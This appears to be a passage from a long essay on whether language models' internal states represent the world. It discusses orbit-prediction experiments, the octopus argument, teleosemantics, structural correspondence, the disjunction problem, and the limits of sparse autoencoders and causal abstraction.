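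If that is right, a grid-shaped plot can mislead researchers about which representation to look for. A model could answer "two steps from apple" by following two links, and the grid in its states might not show this. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) likewise found that editing spatial information changed models' answers, but the features involved were short-lived and differed between tasks. A model could therefore use a spatial representation to follow directions but have no comparable one for questions that give coordinates.

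### Does a model that predicts orbits use Newton's laws?

A model might be able to use a structure it learns in training more widely than one it picks up from a prompt. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses to them. Newton explained the ellipses by a force, which also let him solve problems unrelated to predicting orbits. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics from orbits should need only a little further training to apply them to a new problem.

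The researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

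Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. These findings don't contradict the results of the earlier board edits, because a network can use its board state to find legal moves and still have little information that helps it work out, say, which player has more discs along the edge.

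### Two replies about the planets

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure to calculate the force to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

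Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates as plain numbers. When a network received only the last two positions, which is all that Newton's laws require, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it received the last 100, the probe recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The networks with the longer input also made better predictions. So a network that fails a test of Newton's mechanics may still represent the orbit well in Kepler's terms.

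Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test itself damaged the network's representations. They repeated the orbital experiment and found that further training made the network discard information about speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. Readings from a linear probe on the original, frozen network followed the inverse-square law, with a correlation above 0.90 on unfamiliar systems. After the further training, the correlation was about 0.05.

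The two replies disagree about what went wrong. Liu and colleagues think the original network never had an accurate map of space, whereas Internò and colleagues think it represented the physics and then lost it. Both rely on probes, so they show at most that information about the force was decodable. Vafa and colleagues asked how a network uses what it has already learned when it learns something new, and a network that discards the distance to the sun while learning about gravity does poorly by that standard. But the original network might still have used information about the force for the one task it had learned. A researcher could test this by increasing the represented force along the probe's direction, without changing the weights, and checking whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply towards the sun.

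## Can states formed from text alone be about the world?

The networks that learned to predict orbits received the planets' coordinates, but a language model trained only on text receives sentences about planets. Its internal states might track only how people write about planets, or they might also track the planets themselves. Editing a state and observing the output doesn't easily show which is true, because the output is also text. When philosophers disagree about such states, they mostly disagree about what connects any state, in a brain or a network, to the thing it is about.

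### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument against the idea that states formed from text alone can be about the world. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its answers pass for the other islander's. But it has no experience of coconuts, so it can't connect the signal for them with the fruit.

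Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system understands language. Williams points out that the story raises the same difficulty for internal states. In that form the argument is:

1. A text-only model receives nothing but word forms and the statistical relations between them.
2. A state can be about coconuts only if it has a causal or informational link to coconuts.
3. Word forms and their statistics don't supply such a link.
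4. So no state of a text-only model is about coconuts.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the main views on whether models grasp meaning into five positions. Two accept the conclusion, and each of the others disputes a different premise.

- **Syntax only.** Models learn which forms follow which, and nothing about meaning. Bender and Koller hold this view, as did the philosopher John Searle.
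- **Relations between expressions only.** A model can learn that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, but not what either word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill accept this much and no more.
- **Reference through structure.** The pattern among a model's states mirrors the pattern among things, and no causal link is needed. This denies premise 2. Søgaard defended it in earlier work.
- **Reference through chains of use.** Words reach the model with a history that already ties them to things, so premise 3 is false. Mandelkern and Linzen argue this way.
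- **Reference for chatbots only.** People's feedback gives a chatbot something that text alone does not, so premise 1 is false of chatbots. Søgaard puts Butlin here, along with Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

Søgaard thinks that the first position reduces to the second. Most models can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they have to infer missing words from relations like the one between cars and vehicles. His own view, a sixth position, combines structure and chains of use. Structure might fix what colour words refer to, and chains of use might fix what names refer to.

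Mandelkern and Linzen answer the octopus argument with an example in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (it was Gödel). She knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model's words may refer to things for the same reason, since it also learns them from people who use them that way.

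But this reply explains little about what goes on inside the model. Søgaard objects that a model that had learned only to capitalise the first letter after a full stop would have had the same contact with human text, so its words would refer too. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that inherited reference doesn't yet explain what internal organisation lets it guide the model's behaviour. Showing that a state is about coconuts requires explaining how the state itself is related to coconuts.

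### What a state was selected to do

According to teleosemantics, a state is about what it was selected to carry information about. The earlier suggestion that selection could supply a standard of error comes from this theory. For example, neurons in the visual area V1 respond to edges in a scene, and evolution kept them because they did. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge is in error. Learning can also select states within a single lifetime, so the theory can be applied to trained networks.

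The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), draws two conditions from this tradition. A state is about something in the world if:

1. it stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing, and
2. a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that language models can meet both without cameras or bodies.

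For the first condition, they point out that people write about dogs and uranium because of their dealings with them, so their text carries traces of both. A model's link to dogs and uranium is indirect, but so is most people's link to quarks or ancient cities, which they know about from books and diagrams. Williams sees a significant hurdle here, because people constantly use words when the things they name are absent, such as when they discuss the past or make up stories. That would be a serious problem if a model's state for coconuts had to indicate that a coconut was nearby, but it is less serious if the state carries information about what coconuts are like, since coconuts in novels also mostly float and have hard shells.

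A thought experiment in the 2023 version is meant to weaken the intuition that only the senses can provide the link. In it, millions of people have implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next five seconds. This network has all the sensory detail that a text-only model lacks, but like that model, it has had no direct contact with the world, only records that people produced by living in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory detail and reference are separate matters, and that the recordings differ from text only in how much information about the world they carry. Anyone who thinks that no record can provide the link must say the same of these recordings.

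Their main argument for the second condition is about chatbots. After pretraining, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train another network to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. People often judge factual accuracy, among other things. Suppose a state carries information about which city is Australia's capital and helps the model answer correctly. Training then preserves the weights that produce and use this state because the answers were right, and the state acquires the function of carrying that information. A model that often makes things up can still have such states, since the condition depends on what training selected a state for, not on how often the state succeeds.

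More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that in some domains pretraining can be enough for a model's states to be about the world. There are far more ways to express facts than there are facts. With invented figures of 200 countries and 1,000 sentence patterns that mention a country's capital, a network that memorised every sentence would need 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 entries, while one that stored the capitals and the patterns separately would need 200 + 1,000 = 1,200. A network of limited size will therefore predict better if it separates the facts from their wording. They infer that next-word prediction puts pressure on a network to track the causes behind the text.

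Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest example is Othello-GPT, although its internal representation of the board could equally be about the game transcripts. They accept that ordinary text is much messier than game records, and they expect their argument to work only where prediction provides the right kind of learning signal.

They also suggest that selection might happen within a single prompt. On one theory, a model that sees a few worked examples implicitly searches for the task behind them, and this search favours activation patterns that suit the task. That stretches the idea of selection a long way, because evolution and training keep what works and pass it on, whereas a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.

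### Selected for text, or for what people believe?

Someone who accepts teleosemantics can still deny that training selects for states about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a pretrained model's internal states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of a model's answers. On this view, neither phase of training produces states about the world. The paper also argues that a system can understand things about the world without such states.

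Williams makes a similar point about pretraining. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, pretraining rewards the false continuation. Its falsity has no effect on the reward because the algorithm only compares the predicted word with the word that came next.

The best reply is that a state can be selected for how it improves prediction, as well as for the improvement itself. Natural selection favours hearts because they help animals survive and reproduce, but they do this by pumping blood, and a cardiologist who calls a heart faulty means that it pumps badly. Pretraining might likewise favour a state that improves prediction by tracking which city is the capital. Whether a state is about the world then depends on what it actually contributes, which could differ between domains. Where a false statement dominates the training text, the critics seem to be right, because a network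 that tracked the truth and ignored the text would make worse predictions.

For fine-tuning, the reply is that beliefs can serve as measuring instruments. A farmer who breeds from the hens that weigh most on her scales selects for heavy hens, even though she only looks at the dial. Similarly, people who check an answer before they approve it make the reward depend on the facts. People who judge answers by what sounds right are closer to a farmer with broken scales, who selects for whatever moves the dial. So how far fine-tuning selects for truth depends on how the developers run it, and "human beliefs" is too uniform a description. That description fits least well where an outcome decides the reward. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are not text-only because their training combines language with images and records of physical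 actions. They argue that training keeps some of these models' states because those states help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the kind of grounding that matters is the connection between a representation and a thing in the world, but thinks the problem of how a model's states get this connection is still unsolved.

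The fact that people rate a chatbot's answers doesn't make the content of its states theirs, although a critic might say that its link to the world comes only from them. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer rewards it for stopping. The trainer's judgement decides every reward, but nobody concludes that the dog represents the trainer's opinions about kerbs. The model doesn't need the raters after training either, since a state keeps its history of selection. The critic could reply that the dog sees the kerb and the model doesn't. That is a fair point, but it concerns the first condition, so the objection depends on whether a link that runs through other people's words is good enough. If it isn't, much of what people think about quarks faces the same objection, because they learned it from other people's words.

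Søgaard has a different objection, about the role of history. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning it into a chatbot changes none of its weights. The models before and after fine-tuning are then identical, but on the view that only chatbots refer, only the second model's states are about the world. If people copied both models and shared the copies online, some of the identical files would refer and others wouldn't, depending on which model they came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

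If history helps to fix content, two identical networks could differ in what their states represent. That is odd but perhaps not absurd, since a forged banknote could match a real one molecule for molecule and still be worthless because it came from the wrong press. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less exposed to this objection than Butlin, because they allow that pretraining can sometimes be enough for states to be about the world. A practical drawback of their view is that researchers can't determine a state's content from the finished network alone, however good their probes and edits are.

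### Patterns that mirror the world

The structural reply to the octopus doesn't need a causal link. It relies on a structural correspondence, which is a way of matching internal states to things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. If f matches each state to a thing, then whenever states a and b stand in relation R, the things f(a) and f(b) stand in a corresponding relation S:

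R(a, b) → S(f(a), f(b))

R and S can be quite different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections to each other, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space.

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave prompts containing colour words to three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). They compared the resulting states with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The similarities among the states for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" partly matched the similarities among the colours themselves. The match was modest but statistically significant.

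Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the internal states of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Along some directions, the states were also in the right order, with an event's state falling between those for earlier and later events. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an earlier study by Liétard and colleagues. All the models tested in that study did better than chance at encoding cities' GPS coordinates and which countries share a border, and larger models did better.

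Søgaard adds that researchers can sometimes match the states of one model to those of another without labelled pairs, because the two patterns are so alike. This has allowed them to extract bilingual dictionaries from models trained on two different languages without any translations. He argues that such matching would be impossible if models learned only relations between expressions. The dictionaries seem weak evidence for his claim, since people who speak different languages talk about similar things in similar ways, and both models could be reflecting those habits. Matches between text models and image models, which he also cites, are stronger evidence, because an image model hasn't learned from people's habits of speech.

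### Why mirroring isn't enough

Structural correspondences are very easy to find. Any 16 internal states can be paired at random with any 16 cities, and we can then define a relation that holds between two states whenever their paired cities are less than 100 miles apart. Under this relation the states mirror the map perfectly, and the same method would make them mirror a different map just as well. The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. If mirroring were enough for content, almost everything would represent almost everything else.

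Søgaard replies that researchers aren't free to invent the relation. They compare states by a fixed measure, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a match on that measure is a real discovery. This rules out purely invented correspondences but leaves a second problem, which is worse for models trained on text. People talk about similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words mirror the colours. A state that mirrors those statistics will therefore mirror the colours too. Williams therefore asks whether the model relies on the state's correspondence with the word statistics or its correspondence with the colours.

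His condition, taken largely from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. That means the model's later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states, and the model must succeed at its task because those relations match the relations among the things they correspond to.

The colour of neurons illustrates why sensitivity is needed. Neurons might differ slightly in shade, and their shades might happen to mirror something in their owner's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Language models do seem to respond to some relations among their states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the state, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they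 added the same vector to states that would otherwise have produced other countries' names, it tended to produce those countries' capitals, such as Beijing for China, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams thinks this suggests that a model might use the offset between a country and its capital, but not that it is sensitive to distances among states in general.

Sensitivity meets only half of the condition. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances among its own states. The match would still fail the other half of the condition, because the asteroids have no effect on whether the frog catches food.

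Applying this to a language model requires specifying its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. For Williams, the task depends on how the model was trained. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, while one tuned on human feedback can also have the task of giving true answers. A pretrained model could still exploit a correspondence with the world, because tracking the actual capitals could help it predict text.

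### An experiment on capitals

Williams proposes to change the correspondence with the world and the correspondence with the statistics of text separately, and see which change matters more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, he suggests that texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, although Canberra is the capital.

| Country | Capital | City that texts may mention with it most often |
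|---|---|---|
| Poland | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |

A researcher would make two separate edits to the original states at one layer, one so that they mirror the middle column more closely and the other so that they mirror the right-hand column more closely. If the model uses the real relation between countries and capitals, there should be a layer at which the edit towards the middle column improves performance more than the other edit does. Performance here means the probability given to the words people actually write, for a pretrained model, or the share of answers that are true, for a model tuned on human feedback.

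Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the states of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, when a prompt named a city. They then pushed the states towards or away from the values the probes associated with the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country the city was in. Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the states were already about as accurate as the models could use. Williams notes two gaps. Both models had only been pretrained, so by his account the researchers should have scored them on predicting text rather than geography. They also didn't test whether the states corresponded to something other than location, such as the words that appear near each city's name.

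Søgaard thinks existing studies already show exploitation. He cites studies in which models did better on various tasks when their states more closely matched those of models of other languages, or entries in knowledge bases. But a better model is likely to be better in many ways at once, so these studies are weaker evidence than the results of editing a single model.

Williams's experiment could rule out that an internal state merely tracks which names appear together, but not that it tracks what people assert about capitals. People do write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a state that tracked such assertions would match the middle column as well as a state about the capitals themselves. The two would differ only where the texts are wrong.

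### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She might mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she says this because she has mistaken a cricket bat in the window for the animal, but everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention decides what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of letters could have belonged to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to latch on to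 the conventions of one of them.

An implicit intention, in their sense, is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker does, and it doesn't require a conscious decision. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment called "bat", and whichever one is part of her belief leads her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It works on numbered tokens, and the same kind of network could process amino acids instead. The vector for "bat" is the same whichever meaning is relevant, and the model is trained throughout only to predict tokens.

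Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. Saul Kripke, whose work on names inspired the idea of chains of use, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. If a model can't intend to defer to earlier speakers, it can't inherit what their words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that the outputs seem meaningful, or that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

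The claim about the vector for "bat" is true only at the start of the network. Sakata and colleagues' results on names show that later states can distinguish two entities with the same name. So a model could have one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and either state could lead it to write "bat". Such a state would look quite like an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition. They can still say that both states are only about tokens, but then their case against meaningful outputs depends on a claim about the content of internal states, which is the point in dispute.

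### Satisfying several theories at once

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They argue that models meet conditions from several theories of representation at once, instead of relying on one disputed theory of content. They treat models' lack of perception and bodily feedback as a sceptical challenge to answer, and they consider the evidence on whether models have minds inconclusive.

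This is a sensible way to argue when nobody knows which theory is right, since a conclusion that follows from all of them doesn't depend on the choice. It works better for the claim that a state has some content than for claims about what that content is. Suppose that a state mirrors the layout of cities, and that pretraining selected it for tracking which city names occur together. Under a structural theory, it might be about places, while under a theory based on selection, it might be about words. The state would meet both theories' conditions for having content, but what it represents would depend on which theory is right.

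### Disagreements that an experiment could test

If two networks have the same weights but different histories, every probe and edit will give the same result on both, so no test on the networks can show whether history matters to content. But the theories also depend on claims about what training does to states, and an experiment could prove those claims wrong.

One view is that pretraining selects for states that track co-occurrence. To test this, a researcher could invent a region with 40 towns and train a small model on text about it. The text would give one town's distances from the others correctly, but would keep mentioning it alongside towns at the far end of the region. A probe should place this town near the towns it is often mentioned with if the model's states track co-occurrence, and where the distances put it if they track the layout. Editing the states could then show which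 the model relies on to answer questions that its training text never covered. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from efficiency predicts the layout, at least for a network too small to memorise the text. A result favouring the layout would count against the co-occurrence view, but would leave open whether the states are about the towns or about what the text implies.

The claim that fine-tuning redirects states towards human beliefs is also testable. Suppose a pretrained model has a state that encodes Canberra as Australia's capital, but all the people rating its answers believe the capital is Sydney. After enough training, the model will answer "Sydney". A researcher could then ask the model where the federal parliament meets and how far the capital is from Melbourne, neither of which came up in training. If these answers also fit Sydney, and editing the state makes them fit Canberra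 again, fine-tuning has changed the state to match the raters' belief. If they still depend on a state that encodes Canberra, fine-tuning has only changed what the model says when asked for the capital.

A researcher could test Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about intentions by having a model begin a story in which a bat is stuck in a window, without yet indicating whether it is an animal or a cricket bat. If the model's internal state already favours the animal, the researcher could edit the state to favour the cricket bat. If the story then mentioned a cricketer and a ladder, instead of the wings and torch it would have mentioned without the edit, the state would connect to the output in the way Hattiangadi and Schoubye say an implicit intention does.

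## Is there a fact about which of several things a state represents?

The experiments proposed for towns, capitals and cricket bats compare candidates a researcher named in advance. Someone can usually think of another candidate that fits the results just as well. If the cat state is active for cats and for a few dogs, it might represent cats and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent cats and those dogs. Either something about the model makes one of these descriptions correct, or whoever writes the label chooses between them for convenience.

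### The disjunction problem

The Shiba Inu is a small Japanese dog that owners often call cat-like, because it washes itself and keeps its distance. Suppose the cat state is active on nearly all passages about cats and on some passages about Shibas. On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Since both cats and some Shibas cause this state, the theory implies that it means "cat or cat-like dog". The state would then be true of the Shiba, and of anything else that activates it, because whatever activates it becomes part of its meaning.

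This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised in 1987 and which also arose in the example of the horse and the cow at night. Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty. The causal path from an animal to a brain state also includes the light the animal reflects and the image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't determine which of these the state is about. For a language model, the path runs from the animal through a writer and the writer's words to the tokens.

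The same problem arises when people label a feature. Someone who labels it "cats" treats the Shiba passages as noise, and someone who labels it "cat-like animals" treats them as evidence, but neither label establishes which they are.

The usual reply is that a state represents whatever training selected it to indicate. If the state improved the model's predictions about cats and harmed its predictions about Shibas, training kept it because it helped with cats, and its activity on Shibas is an error. If it improved both, training favoured content that covers both. A researcher could check by deleting the state on each group of training passages, preferably at several points during training, and measuring the change in prediction error. But if the training text hardly mentioned Shibas, selection doesn't settle whether the state represents cats alone or both.

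### Dictionaries that disagree

The problem arises before anyone labels a feature, because researchers must first find it, and the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose, who trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starts and found that they learned substantially different features.

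Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure the effect of training data size. They trained sparse autoencoders on internal states from Google's Gemma-2-2B and matched their features one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They did this twice, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the direction it adds to the internal state. A feature counted as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

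| Type of autoencoder | Training tokens | Both matchings agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

These figures show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that autoencoders learn the same features, although the figures don't measure the effect of the random start. The autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but fewer than half of their features were shared. In one pair of moderately similar matched features, one responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

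More data won't necessarily solve this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge under certain assumptions, one of which is that every best solution contains the same features. A small invented example shows how that can fail. Suppose that a passage about a cat has the internal state (1, 0), a passage about a dog has (0, 1), and a passage about both has (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reproduce all three states exactly:

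- **Dictionary A** has "cats" (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1).
- **Dictionary B** has "pets" (1, 1), "cats rather than dogs" (1, −1) and "dogs rather than cats" (−1, 1).

Dictionary A uses one feature for a passage about a single animal and two for a passage about both. Dictionary B uses two for a single animal, since (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), but only one for both. Which dictionary is sparser therefore depends on how often the texts mention the animals together. "Pets" here means "cats or dogs", so the disjunction problem is a choice between two sets of axes for the same space.

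Some of the disagreement may be harmless in this way. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that change with the random start contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that reappear from one start to another. This suggests that the model has a stable structure which different dictionaries divide up differently. That structure doesn't make one set of labels correct, because the space in the example is the same whichever dictionary describes it.

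A dictionary can also make a model appear to make errors. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, by Jumbly Grindrod, describes a problem called feature absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", both are active whenever "Lily" appears. The pressure to use few features can turn the general one into "women's names other than Lily". Similarly, a "cats" feature might stop responding to Siamese cats once the dictionary has a Siamese feature. The model would then seem to have failed to represent a Siamese as a cat, although the autoencoder caused the apparent failure.

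### What activates a feature and what it does

Even with a fixed dictionary, a feature can have two descriptions. Its encoder weights, e, determine what activates it, and its decoder weights, d, determine what it adds to the internal state. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, gave every token in the vocabulary a score for each:

input score = e · (the token's embedding)

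output score = d · (the token's output weights)

The embedding is the vector with which a token enters the network, and the researchers normalised d before calculating the output score.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic on one of these readings if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers were semantic on the output reading, but over half were in the last. On the input reading, the share was very high at first and fell to almost none after the first third of the network. The two readings were much more alike in the Gemma-2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens.

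The percentages depend on where the researchers set their thresholds, and the spelling test might exclude a feature that favours "purr", "meow" and "whiskers". But the output reading describes real effects. Liu and Deng compared deleting a semantic feature with deleting a comparable non-semantic one. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, deleting the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more. Other features mainly affected which positions the next layer attended to. Such a feature may not correspond to a recognisable token on either reading.

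A good candidate for a state's content is the condition that both tends to activate the state and makes its effects useful. Neither the state's causes nor its effects give the content by themselves. A road sign, for example, is there because a highway authority put it up, and it makes drivers slow down, but it means that a bend is coming, which is why slowing down is the right response. Landau and Keren similarly stress that content depends on how the rest of a system uses a state as well as on what produces it.

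This helps with the Shiba example. If the cat state makes "purr" more likely, its activity on a passage about a Shiba is probably a mistake, because dogs don't purr. If it only makes words like "washes" and "aloof" more likely, those words fit Shibas as well as cats, so "cat-like animal" better describes what the state represents.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Researchers often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as "work out whether the animal is a cat, then choose the sound it makes". In a method called causal abstraction, they look for a map φ that rearranges an internal state h into parts corresponding to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part for one variable with its value from another input, and convert the result back:

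z = φ(h), replace part of z to get z′, then h′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, the intervention counts as a success. This seems a much stricter test than correlation.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ, the map used to match a network to an algorithm, can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Such a match can therefore be uninformative. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different internal states, so no information about the input is lost, and that the internal states at a given layer can produce every possible output. Their formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

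The first two assumptions allow the map to do the classifying instead of the network. Suppose a network's state is a single number: 0.2 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog", 0.7 for "car" and 0.9 for "cot". An unrestricted map can contain a table that assigns "animal" to 0.2 and 0.5, or one that assigns "starts with C" to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. After an intervention, the map can set the state to whichever number makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to give each word a different number and be able to produce each answer.

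Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. In one of their tasks, a model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough map, the interventions succeeded 100% of the time on untrained language models with random weights. The researchers also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

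The obvious reply is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. In the example above, a linear map with a single cut-off at 0.6 can separate the animals from the other words, but no single cut-off separates "dog" from the three words that start with C. Sutter and colleagues agree that requiring a linear map avoids the problem. They call the result a dilemma because allowing any map lets researchers "find" whatever they are looking for, but allowing only linear maps may make them miss information. There is growing evidence that models store some information nonlinearly.

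*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher has proposed. More flexible maps make this more likely. In one test, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The model may still represent number in some other way, so finding an imitation doesn't show that the real feature is missing.

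Philosophers have long made a version of this argument. If we can match a physical system's states to a computation however we like, almost anything carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had expected causal requirements to prevent this, and treats the new proof as an even stronger argument that such matches are trivial.

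Researchers can test a kind of map on an untrained network instead of just choosing between linear maps and unlimited ones. If it succeeds there too, the success is due to the map. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed gives some information about the network. But even a well-chosen map won't distinguish "cat" from "cat or cat-like dog" if none of the test inputs mentions a cat-like dog.

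### Why agreement between models doesn't help

If several independently trained models all had the same cat state, that might seem to settle what it represents. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models develop increasingly similar internal states because they are all approximating the same reality, an idea they named the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence compares geometry. For each pair of inputs, they measure how similar model f's two states are and how similar model g's are, and check whether

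K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ K_g(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where K is the similarity score. The match improves as models get larger, even between models trained on text and models trained on images.

Landau and Keren object that this can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose both models place passages about Shibas close to passages about cats. They might both represent cats and make the same mistake, or both represent cat-like animals and be right, and the similarity scores would be the same either way. Similarly, if two smoke alarms both go off whenever someone burns toast, we can't tell from their agreement whether those are false alarms.

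Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed mathematically that larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities. When they corrected for this, many of the reported matches disappeared, but some local similarities remained. This result fits the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

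### Meaning as a place in a network

Holists about meaning think that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to many or all of the other words in the language, and they reject the idea that each state or word gets its content separately. On this view, "cat" means what it does because of how it relates to words like "kitten", "dog", "vet" and "purr". Grindrod and colleagues have argued that language models treat word meaning in this way, since a model places words with similar meanings close together. Two models with different internal spaces can therefore capture the same meanings if the same words are neighbours in both.

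Sparse features seem to challenge the view that a word's meaning comes from its neighbours. If a model builds "king" out of features such as "royal", "male" and "leader", the word's meaning might come from those features instead. Grindrod tests this idea on the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes himself "growing grim". In a small one-layer model, only four features contributed noticeably to this token.

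| What the feature responds to | Activity, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of the word "grow" | 45.4% |
| First-person words, actions and the passage of time | 15.0% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.4% |
| Verbs about the body | 8.3% |

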